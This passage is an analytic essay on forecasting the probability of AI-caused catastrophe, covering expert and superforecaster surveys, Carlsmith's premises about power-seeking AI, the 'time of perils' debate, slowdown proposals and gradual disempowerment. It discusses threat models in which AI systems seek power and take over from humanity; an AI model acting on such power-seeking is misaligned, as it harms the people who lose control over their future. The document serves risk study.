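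An AI system could be dangerous without meeting these conditions. A company might keep its best system for internal use, or the system might cost ten times as much as a person. It might be superb at hacking and persuasion but mediocre at architecture. The panelists might also take a few years to agree that a system qualifies. So the panel's dates are probably too late for estimating the risk of takeover. An estimate that counts risk only from the arrival of AGI in LEAP's sense could miss a takeover that happens earlier. A better estimate would define arrival by the abilities that worry the forecaster and shift the dates to match.

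The panel also answered months before the mathematical results that alarmed Christiano in the fall, and some members would presumably give earlier dates now.

### Forecasts that assume powerful AI

Many forecasters seem to start from the arrival of AGI when they estimate the risk of catastrophe, because their estimates rise sharply when they are asked to assume that AGI has arrived. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a follow-up survey that asked participants to assume AGI by 2070. AGI meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or AI that transforms the world about as profoundly. The table gives the medians for those who answered.

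| Group | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% | 3% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% | 7% |

Assuming that AGI is built by 2070 more than quadruples the superforecasters' estimate for 2100, from 0.225% to 1%, and triples the experts'. Someone who held the superforecasters' figures and thought that all the AI risk this century came from AGI built by 2070 would have to put the chance of AGI by that date at about 22% (0.225% divided by 1%). The same calculation with the experts' figures gives 33%.

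These implied chances are probably too low, because the two questions differ. The tournament question was whether AI would cause human extinction or cut the population below 5,000. The follow-up question was only about human extinction and didn't mention a cause, so a nuclear war that killed everyone would count. Some of the increase may therefore have nothing to do with AI.

The last column suggests that the experts and superforecasters have different views of the lag. By 2100, AGI built by 2070 would have existed for at least thirty years. The experts add only one point for the century after 2100, so they may expect most of the danger to have come by then. The superforecasters triple their estimate, which fits a danger that takes a long time to develop, though other causes of extinction could again explain part of the increase.

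The follow-up also gave estimates under a different assumption, that world output in some year before 2070 would exceed 115% of its previous yearly peak. The superforecasters' estimates stayed at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, but the experts' fell to 3% and 5%. The experts apparently thought explosive growth implied less risk than AI that could replace all human labor.

LEAP ran a similar comparison in May and June 2026, using a global catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead) as the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for AI-related catastrophes under two scenarios. If progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, the forecasts are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical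 tasks, the forecasts for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

The rapid forecast is about twelve times the slow one for 2030, but only five times for 2050 and 2100. This is roughly what the formula predicts. Both scenarios describe AI in 2030, so a world with slow progress until then can still get powerful AI in 2040 or 2060. The slow forecast of 2% for 2100 includes the risk from those later arrivals.

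In the rapid scenario, half of the 10% risk of an AI-caused catastrophe falls between 2050 and 2100, at least twenty years after AI has caught up with the best humans. If the danger came only in the first few years after arrival, nearly all of the risk would fall before 2040. The median expert must therefore expect either a long delay between arrival and catastrophe or a danger that continues for decades. LEAP also asked about catastrophes from any cause, which the median expert put at 15% by 2100 in the same scenario. That is 5 points higher than the AI forecast, so omitting the cause from a question can change the estimate considerably.

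### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% by 2070, mentioned earlier, comes from a longer chain of six premises. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), one premise covers the arrival of powerful AI and the other five cover what happens next. Such AI surpasses the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, makes plans, and understands what it could gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware).

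The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises, as Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true, and all six must come true by 2070.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Carlsmith's running total | Superforecasters, 2023 |
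|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
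| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

The last five premises give the 8% risk after arrival mentioned earlier. But that figure covers doom only up to 2070, and systems that arrive in 2068 would have two years to take over. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk that systems arriving by 2070 ever cause a catastrophe should therefore be at least 8%, and probably more. He says his 5% estimate would be higher if he used a later date or assumed that advanced AI arrives. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the premises came true.

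In May 2022 he raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. If the last five premises had kept the same probabilities, even certainty that APS systems would arrive by 2070 would have given only 8%. So he had probably become more worried about what happens after they arrive, not just about how soon they arrive. The two are hard to separate completely, because earlier arrival leaves more time before 2070 for the other premises to come true.

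In late 2025, Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future, but he gave no date. He may have become more worried since 2022, or he may still have put the risk by 2070 at a little over 10% and just left out the deadline.

The superforecasters thought APS systems were more likely, and safe ones harder to build, than Carlsmith did. Their overall risk estimate was lower because they doubted that the systems would do enormous damage and, above all, that the damage would grow into a loss of human power. A reader who saw only the totals could easily assume that they expected slow AI progress.

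Their total also depends on the method. Multiplying their six medians gives about 0.2%, but they gave 1% when they estimated the whole chain. Medians of separate questions needn't multiply to the median of the whole, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. But it fits a common complaint that multiplying many steps makes estimates too low. People hesitate to go as high as 95% for any single step, and six steps at 80% give 26%, while six at 95% give 74%. People may also fail to imagine how alarming the world would already look if the first four premises had come true.

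Carlsmith acknowledges this problem. He also acknowledges that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false, and he would add a percentage point or two for that. His total ranged from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he entered his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be closer to 4%.

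Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about the risk by 2200. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. A single forecaster with those figures would put the risk by 2200 at 2.4% (0.4 × 6%) or more, compared with the group's 1% by 2070. The extra 130 years probably explain some of the difference. The definitions may also explain some of it, since the group gave APS systems an 80% chance of arriving by 2070, twice the chance it gave AGI.

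An estimate with a deadline can also count a dangerous world as a success. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objects that the chain measures whether people avoid a catastrophe, when it should measure whether they reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. If people in 2070 are barely containing hostile AI systems, they have avoided catastrophe by Carlsmith's deadline, but they are not safe. So even if 5% was right for 2070, nobody should use it as an estimate of the total risk.

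Carlsmith's chain covers only AI systems that seek power against people's wishes, so it leaves out, for example, a dictator who uses obedient AI to rule forever. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, assumes AGI by 2070 and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at about 6%. Including other AGI-related catastrophes doubles it to 12%.

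### Surer of the outcome than of the date

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought Carlsmith's estimate was far too low. In comments on the report, he gave an 85% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. If they were, he thought there was about a 95% chance that alignment would be hard in roughly Carlsmith's sense, and if it was, a 95% chance of catastrophe. Multiplying the three gives about 77%. He was therefore more confident that APS systems would lead to catastrophe if they were feasible (about 90%) than that they would be feasible by 2070.

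In 2025, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its title is a claim about what follows from building superintelligence and includes no date. They think that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence goals that would let humanity survive, and that present methods won't produce such goals by luck. If so, the outcome is the same whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2045. The date depends on many other things, including chip supply, investment, politics and ideas nobody has had yet, so someone can be almost sure of the outcome without knowing when it will come.

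Someone who thinks powerful AI is very likely to cause doom can still give a fairly low estimate for the near future, because the arrival date is uncertain. With LEAP's arrival dates, a 90% risk on arrival and no lag between arrival and doom, the probability of doom is 36% by 2050 and 72% by 2100. A reader who sees only the 36% might think the forecaster is quite hopeful about powerful AI.

Two people can also give the same short-term figure because their large disagreements about arrival and danger cancel out. Suppose Ana gives powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 90% chance of causing doom if it arrives, while Ben gives it 90% and 10%, respectively. Assuming no lag between arrival and doom, both put the chance of doom by 2030 at 9%. If both put the chance of arrival by 2100 at 95% and keep the same estimates of the danger, Ana's figure for 2100 is about 86% and Ben's is 9.5%.

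Ana's position is harder to defend for distant arrival dates than for near ones. Researchers might learn a lot about alignment by 2060, and governments might impose rules that nobody would accept now. To keep the risk at 90% for every arrival date, she has to believe that almost none of this would help. Someone can reasonably be more certain of the outcome than of the date, but they still need to say how a much later date would change the risk.

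### Does a later arrival lower the risk or only postpone it?

Delaying powerful AI lowers the total risk over unlimited time only if it also lowers the chance of doom on arrival. Otherwise, it only postpones the risk. Suppose a slowdown pushes all of LEAP's arrival dates back by ten years, while the risk on arrival stays at 10% with no lag. The chance of doom by 2050 falls from 4% to 2.2%, but the chance of doom by 2100 falls only from 8% to 7.4%. These are the same figures as for a ten-year lag.

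If researchers use the extra decade well and the risk on arrival drops to 5%, the estimates become 1.1% by 2050 and 3.7% by 2100. If the slowdown backfires and the risk on arrival rises to 12%, the estimates become 2.6% and 8.9%. The slowdown would then lower the estimate for 2050 but raise the one for 2100, so a lower estimate for 2050 is poor evidence that a slowdown has worked.

In 2026, several people called for a slowdown because they expected it to do more than postpone the danger. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on *AI 2040*, a plan by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that had published a grim scenario called AI 2027 the year before. In the plan, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction.

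According to the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the world would spend the decade solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. The economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes a similar view from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who said in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place.

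The main argument for expecting a lower total risk is that safety research takes time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, thinks this holds even if AI systems do most of the research, because they need time too. In an illustrative race between two countries, he supposes a 50% chance of extinction if one country builds superintelligence first and 60% if the other does, but only 10% if neither rushes. With those numbers, not rushing lowers the risk when superintelligence arrives, so the benefit would remain over any horizon.

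The Forecasting Research Institute found that optimists and pessimists on the LEAP panel agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead people to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* also treats the higher risk of takeover if powerful AI arrives early as important, but disputes that efforts to make AI go well matter most in those scenarios.

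A slowdown can also fail to lower the risk, or even raise it. Chips may keep improving while companies hold back from training stronger models, a buildup Carlsmith calls an overhang. Once the limits end, AI could advance suddenly, and people would have less time to react than if progress had been steady. He worries more that enforcing an international slowdown would concentrate power over AI in a few hands, or that democracies would hold back while authoritarian states caught up. A badly designed slowdown could also provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. Even a good one would delay the benefits of safe superintelligence, including its help against other dangers.

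How much a slowdown helps also depends on who slows down. A company with a six-month lead can spend six months on safety without falling behind. If it pauses for longer, less careful companies take the lead, and powerful AI may arrive almost as soon as it would have without the pause. An agreement that covers everyone avoids this, but it has to stop dangerous work while allowing the alignment research that the extra time is for, and the two often overlap.

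Carlsmith still favors building the ability to slow down, and says even limited or temporary success could help a lot. That seems right if most of the relevant companies and countries take part and researchers use the time, since ten more years of work on a poorly understood problem would probably achieve something. The case is much weaker for a ban that everyone expects to collapse. In the LEAP example, a ten-year delay would not lower the figure for 2100 if the risk on arrival rose even slightly, from 10% to 10.8%.

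### Base rates per year and per invention

Some forecasters distrust chains of guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet. They start from a base rate, which is how often past events resembling the arrival of superhuman AI led to catastrophe. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects many such comparisons, including asteroid strikes, dangerous inventions, faulty products and the arrival of humans among other large animals.

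The comparisons produce very different estimates. Those based on known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and supernovas, put the chance of extinction over fifty years at 0.056% at most. Those based on past encounters between newly capable species and existing ones range from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.7%. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of human extinction from AGI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the comparisons. He concludes that the danger deserves attention even without speculative arguments, but that most comparisons don't support a chance of doom above 50%.

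No past invention has wiped out humanity, but a rate of zero would mean that none ever could. He therefore used a standard statistical starting assumption, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. After n dangerous inventions with no extinction, it gives the next one a 0.5 / (n + 1) probability of causing human extinction. That is about 6% after seven such inventions and about 0.6% after eighty. His own results run from 0.61% to 6.33%, depending on what counts as a separate dangerous invention. He warns that these results depend heavily on the starting assumption.

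A base rate also needs a unit, such as a year or a product. The risk of an asteroid strike builds up over time because one could happen in any year, while the risk that a car model has a fatal defect is counted once per model. Superhuman AI could resemble either, so Freitas-Groff made separate estimates for the first ten years after its invention, the first fifty years, and the invention as a single event with no time limit. He calls the choice between them "a bit of a judgment call".

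The fifty years start with the invention, so if it comes in 2040, an estimate for 2070 should cover only the first thirty of them.

LEAP's arrival dates show how much the estimate depends on the unit of the base rate. Suppose the base rate is 4% per invention and any catastrophe follows at once. With a 40% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2050 and an 80% chance that it arrives by 2100, the probability of doom is 0.4 × 4% = 1.6% by 2050 and 0.8 × 4% = 3.2% by 2100. It cannot exceed 4% over any horizon.

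If the 4% is instead the risk over each fifty years after arrival, it works out at about 0.08% a year. The probability of doom by 2050 is then about 0.4%, because if powerful AI has arrived by then, it has probably arrived recently. By 2100 the probability is about 2.9%, almost the same as in the first case. But the cumulative risk keeps growing for as long as the AI exists, and reaches 56% a thousand years after arrival.

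## Whether the yearly risk ever falls

A constant yearly risk of 0.2% adds up to 18% over a century, 86% over a thousand years, and certainty over unlimited time. If the risk instead starts at 0.2% and halves every twenty years, the total never exceeds about 6%. Yet counting from the start of 2027, the two forecasts give similar totals by the end of 2050, 4.7% and 3.3%. You can therefore learn very little about a person's long-run view from their estimate for 2050.

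### When the total stops growing

The chance of surviving forever is the product of the chances of surviving each year. As long as no single year brings certain doom, that product stays above zero if the yearly risks add up to a finite number, and shrinks to zero if they don't. A constant 0.2% adds another 0.002 every year, so the sum eventually passes any number you name. When the risk halves every twenty years, each year's risk is about 96.6% of the one before, and the sum is

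0.002 / (1 − 0.966) ≈ 0.059

The chance of catastrophe over all time is then 1 − e^(−0.059) = 5.7%.

The yearly risk can keep falling forever and still add up to an infinite total if it falls too slowly. Suppose a yearly risk of 0.2% takes a hundred years to halve, then two hundred years to halve again, then four hundred, and so on. Each period is twice as long as the last but half as dangerous per year, so each carries the same 13% chance of catastrophe if humanity reaches it. The cumulative chance of catastrophe is 38% after a thousand years and 84% after a million, and it eventually approaches 100%.

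Yearly risks that add up to infinity can still matter little in practice. If the only remaining risk were a constant 1 in 10,000 per century, catastrophe would eventually be certain, but its cumulative probability wouldn't reach 50% for almost 700,000 years. The chance that AI is the cause can also be well below 100%, because another catastrophe could happen first.

Few people are sure which pattern holds. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to stay at 0.2% or to halve every twenty years should put the chance of eventual catastrophe at 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 5.7% = 53%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the risk never falls, so their long-run p(doom) depends mostly on how likely they think that is.

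### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilization gains the power to destroy itself before it has the wisdom to handle that power, a stage he called the time of perils. The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known recent case for the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), where he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, including one in ten from unaligned AI. He breaks down the one in ten in the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He gives a 50% chance that somebody builds AI more intelligent than humanity this century and, if so, a 20% chance that people lose control of their future.

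Ord therefore gives a 50% chance that nobody will have built such AI by 2120. If someone is certain to build it eventually, and the transition is just as dangerous whenever it comes, the AI risk rises from 10% as the horizon lengthens and levels off at 20%. It could level off lower, since a later transition may be safer and another catastrophe may come first.

Ord thinks the dangerous period can last only a handful of centuries, because humanity will either reduce the risk or fail to survive it. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. He hopes humanity will reach "existential security", a state in which the risk is low and stays low.

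His book also gives about even odds that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and goes on to fulfill its potential. That leaves at most a 40% chance of a later catastrophe for those who survive the next hundred years, because 5/6 × 0.6 = 1/2. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, their cumulative risk would reach 40% in less than three centuries, so Ord must expect the risk per century to fall a lot. Even his one in six assumes that people respond to the danger. He would put the risk at about one in three if they kept mostly ignoring it.

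These figures are rough. Ord says each of his estimates for particular dangers could easily be three times too high or too low, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that even this is too confident. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of his estimates had moved far and that the good and bad news about AI roughly balanced out. That was before the events of 2026 that alarmed Christiano.

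It may seem suspicious that our own century happens to be the most dangerous. The philosopher Will MacAskill, who put existential risk this century below 1%, reasoned that if humanity might last a million centuries, the starting odds that this one is the most important are about one in a million. (He later softened his position.) Ord replied that earlier centuries should get higher starting odds, because if humanity goes extinct or reaches lasting safety early on, no later century can be the most important. He also prefers to count people instead of centuries. About 5% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which puts the starting odds nearer one in twenty. Ord's reply is a good answer to the suspicion of coincidence, but it gives no reason to expect the risk to fall.

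### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, the philosopher whose estimate was one in five million, thinks the claim that the yearly risk will fall needs a much stronger argument than anyone has given. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he points out that people usually call the present risk high because new technology has brought unprecedented destructive power. Future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise.

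He begins with a model in which every century of human life has the same value *v*, the risk per century is always *r*, and a catastrophe ends all value. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

If the risk stays at 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with almost a thousand centuries at 0.1%. Halving the risk for this century alone adds half a century of value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more danger, but the future it protects is worth less.

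*High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, also considers cutting the risk in every future century. A 90% cut, from 20% to 2% per century, adds only 45 centuries of value. The remaining 2% never shrinks, so the sum of the risks over all future centuries is still infinite.

Thorstad then lets the risk fall. Humanity faces the high risk *r* for *N* centuries and a lower risk *q* after that, so the value becomes

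V = [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)ᴺ × v(1 − q)/q

The factor (1 − r)ᴺ is the chance of surviving the perilous centuries. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 |

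The value is very large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. A drop from 20% to 1% is far too small.

Ord accepts what the constant-risk model implies, but thinks a realistic model should allow the yearly risk to fall later. In such a model, a high risk today again makes prevention more important. This is right, but it leaves open how likely the risk is to fall.

Others reply that the fall doesn't have to be likely. Bernard (2023) notes in *Charting the precipice* that even a 10% chance of a vast future could make preventing catastrophe worth more than other causes. Thorstad responds to such replies that if you give the time of perils a one-in-100,000 chance, you should divide the value of protecting the far future by 100,000.

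The reply doesn't support a low long-run p(doom), even if it succeeds as an argument about value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk drops from 20% to 0.01% per century after two centuries, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. The expected future is worth about 640 centuries, compared with four if the risk is sure to stay at 20%. But the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years is still 84%. The small chance of a very long future greatly raises the expected value but lowers the probability of catastrophe only slightly.

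### Reasons to expect a fall

Many people who worry about AI also expect it to end the danger. Bernard quotes a researcher who says, "Aligned AI blocks threats from misaligned AI". Aligned AI could also help detect new diseases or enforce treaties that people can't enforce alone. But to keep the total risk finite, it would have to deal with every serious danger indefinitely. Bernard lists ways this could fail. AI might make the world richer without making it safer, speed up dangerous technologies faster than defenses, or help humanity survive this crisis only for another to follow.

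Bernard, writing for the research group Rethink Priorities, breaks the full case into 18 premises and thinks it reasonable to give them a low joint probability. Several of the premises concern morality or whether the future would be good and have no bearing on the chance of catastrophe, so his doubts about the full case don't imply equally strong doubts that risk will fall. Thorstad sets the AI argument aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. That is a big omission for anyone applying his objection to p(doom), since no other reason for expecting risk to fall is as specific to AI.

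Ord puts more weight on institutions. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview, he compares humanity to an adolescent who is strong enough to get into trouble but rarely thinks more than a few hours ahead. He hopes for better international institutions and for humanity to become more patient and prudent. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail. Some countries contain more than 5% of the world's people, so uniting all countries would multiply the stake each of these has in human survival by twenty at most, and he thinks the time of perils hypothesis requires a far bigger change. Cooperation could reduce the risk by more than this argument implies if rivalry itself causes the danger. But in Carlsmith's illustrative race, a 10% risk of extinction remains even if neither country rushes.

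Settling space is another proposal, which Sagan and Elon Musk have both supported. If ten settlements each had an independent 10% risk per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be one in ten billion. If the number of settlements kept growing, the risk summed over all future centuries could even be finite. Thorstad agrees that this would work against asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 per century. A few colonists on Mars could do little to stop a superintelligence that had taken over Earth. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but they probably won't exist for thousands of years.

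In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, Rendall (2024) thinks that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer", and that dealing with one danger at a time won't be enough. Settling space could be that game-changer only if disasters stay local. In the example with ten settlements, if one disaster in a hundred spread everywhere, a risk of at least 0.1% per century would remain however many settlements people built. Space settlement barely affects forecasts for 2050 or 2100.

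The last reason is lock-in, when an arrangement of power or values becomes so stable that nobody can change it. A world government that used AI to suppress every serious threat might be an example. Once a good order is locked in, the yearly risk is close to zero and the horizon curve is flat. But a permanent dictatorship would also be locked in, which is itself an existential catastrophe. If an order locks in around 2080 and has a 10% chance of being terrible, the curve jumps then and stays level afterward.

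Lock-in also conflicts with being able to correct mistakes. The AI 2040 plan aims to keep changes reversible, but if people can undo a bad arrangement, they can probably undo a good one too. Ord proposes locking in safety first and taking a long time to decide everything else. Nobody knows whether any institution could last that long, and Thorstad doubts that bodies founded today will have successors in millions of years.

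### Growth that pays for safety

Thorstad thinks the best argument for a fall is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later developed it with the economist Philip Trammell. Society divides its workers between producing goods and making the world safer, and the risk in year *t* is

δₜ = δ × Cₜ^ε × Hₜ^(−β)

Here C is consumption and H is the output of safety work. The exponent ε sets how strongly consumption raises the risk, β sets how strongly safety work lowers it, and δ is a constant. Poor societies spend little on safety because they badly need more goods, so growth raises the risk. As people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and they have more to lose, so they put more of their work into safety. The risk therefore rises, peaks and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Some have proposed the same pattern for income and pollution.

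The exponents determine whether the total is finite. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year and safety output by 4%. If both exponents are 1, each year's risk is 1.02 / 1.04 = 98.1% of the previous year's, and a risk that starts at 0.2% adds up to about 10% over all time. If ε is 2 and the other exponent is still 1, the ratio becomes 1.02² / 1.04 = 1.0004, so the risk never falls and catastrophe is eventually certain. Aschenbrenner warns in his original draft that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if growth raises the risk strongly and the returns to research diminish quickly.

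According to *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), speeding up all technology may raise the yearly risk at first but lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. One reason is that humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. If a level carries a 0.2% risk each year, spending a hundred years there carries an 18% chance of catastrophe, while spending fifty carries a 9.5% chance. Faster growth could therefore raise the estimated risk by 2050 but lower the estimate for the far future. A newer version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) adds that stagnation isn't safe once a risky technology exists, and that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero.

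The 2024 result is a weak argument for racing to build AI because it assumes that every sector speeds up together, including safety, and that the danger comes from the time people spend living with a technology. If the danger instead comes from each invention, speed doesn't reduce it. Ten inventions with a 2% risk each have a total risk of about 18%, whether they take fifty years or five hundred.

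Thorstad also thinks that technology drives the main dangers more than consumption does, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one toward Earth. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, but each country would rather let others pay for global safety. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are. The race between AI companies, and between the US and China, looks more like that kind of rivalry than like a poor society that can't afford safety.

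A contributor to the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* attributes the model's result to the assumptions that safety research reduces the risk exponentially and does so fast. Someone who doubts that alignment research works this way has little reason to rely on the model.

### How the risk could rise instead

People could also lose control of the future without any AI system seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the fact that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. For over a century, about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labor. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose to companies that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to please its citizens, much like one funded by oil. If AI also runs its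 police and army, the government no longer has to worry that officers will refuse orders.

Fixing one problem can worsen another. For example, if the state pays everybody an income from AI profits, people depend on a state that doesn't depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay comfortable while losing all influence, or might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food. They expect the loss to be effectively irreversible. Aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent it, which weakens the hope that aligned AI will end the time of perils.

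Oil states only partly support this argument. Some have treated their citizens generously despite not needing their taxes, but oil states still need people to run ministries and armies, so they can't show how a state that needs nobody would behave. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. A long pause, or a crisis that made voters and governments resist, might stop the decline these scenarios describe.

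Gradual disempowerment is hard to fit into a forecast because it has no obvious date. The yearly risk could be almost zero until 2050, then grow as people hand over more of their work and decisions. Eventually they could no longer reverse the process, perhaps without anyone noticing when that happened. A question about extinction by 2050 would miss this risk, and Ord's estimate of one in ten may miss it too. His book mentions "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future", but *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* says it is unclear whether his figure includes it.

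The long-run risk could also be high because humanity has to survive several transitions to stronger AI. If each transition carries Ord's 20% risk, the total is 67% after five transitions and 89% after ten. If the risk starts at 20% but halves with each transition, the total never exceeds about 35%. Christiano's 2023 estimates are consistent with a falling risk: 15% for a takeover by human-built AI, then about 8% for a takeover by its smarter successors if people get through the first stage. Two stages are too few to show that the risk would keep halving, but it plausibly could if aligned AI helps to align its successors.

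Finally, dangerous abilities may become easier to acquire. In his 2024 talk, Ord said that very few people want to release a catastrophic bioweapon, but that AI could increase the number of people who can. If a thousand people are able to cause a catastrophe and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk is 0.1%. With a hundred thousand such people, it is 9.5%. Better defenses could offset this. Ord's examples are cleaner indoor air and genetic sequencing that detects unknown pathogens, both of which help against many diseases. Some forecasters would count a pandemic caused with AI's help toward p(doom), while others would count only disasters that AI systems cause on their own.

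### The curve after 2050

The table gives five invented forecasts that all start in 2027 and reach 5% by the end of 2050.

| Yearly risk | By 2100 | By 3000 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 15% | 88% | 100% |
| Halves every 20 years | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Stays constant until 2200, then falls to 0.01% per century | 15% | 31% | 100%, but over millions of years |
| Rises by 1% a year until 2100, then falls by 2% a year | 19% | 33% | 33% |
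| Triples after 2050 and stays there | 31% | over 99% | 100% |

The second row matches the view that aligned AI or a good lock-in will end the danger within decades. The third is closer to Ord's view that the danger will last a handful of centuries, and the fourth follows the same pattern as the growth model. The last row fits gradual disempowerment, or a world in which dangerous AI keeps getting cheaper.

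Asking these forecasters about 2100 would separate the most hopeful from the most worried, but not the forecasters in the first and third rows, who both give 15%. Those two agree about every year until 2200, so nothing that happens before then could show which of them is right about the fall in yearly risk.

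## What forecasters say for 2030, 2050 and 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked three groups of forecasters about AI catastrophes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Answers for several dates show when a group expects the danger to come, as well as how large it thinks the danger is.

The oldest forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts wrote detailed reasons for their forecasts and refined both in teams. Participants could win prizes for good reasons, and for dates after 2030 the organizers rewarded them for accurately predicting each other's forecasts. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the range of dates will let researchers check over the coming decades whether people who forecast the short run well also do well for 2030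 and 2050.

LEAP, the panel whose AGI dates appeared earlier, is larger, with 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel answered the catastrophe questions between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The newest project, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), uses four AI models instead of people.

The table gives each group's median forecast. "Extinction" includes the human population falling below 5,000, and a "catastrophe" is the death of a tenth of humanity.

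| Forecasters | Date and method | AI causes | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022, tournament with team debate | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | Same | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters | Same | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 30 AI experts | Same | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026, panel survey | Catastrophe | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
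| AIRO, four AI models | September 10, 2026, separate web research | Catastrophe | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

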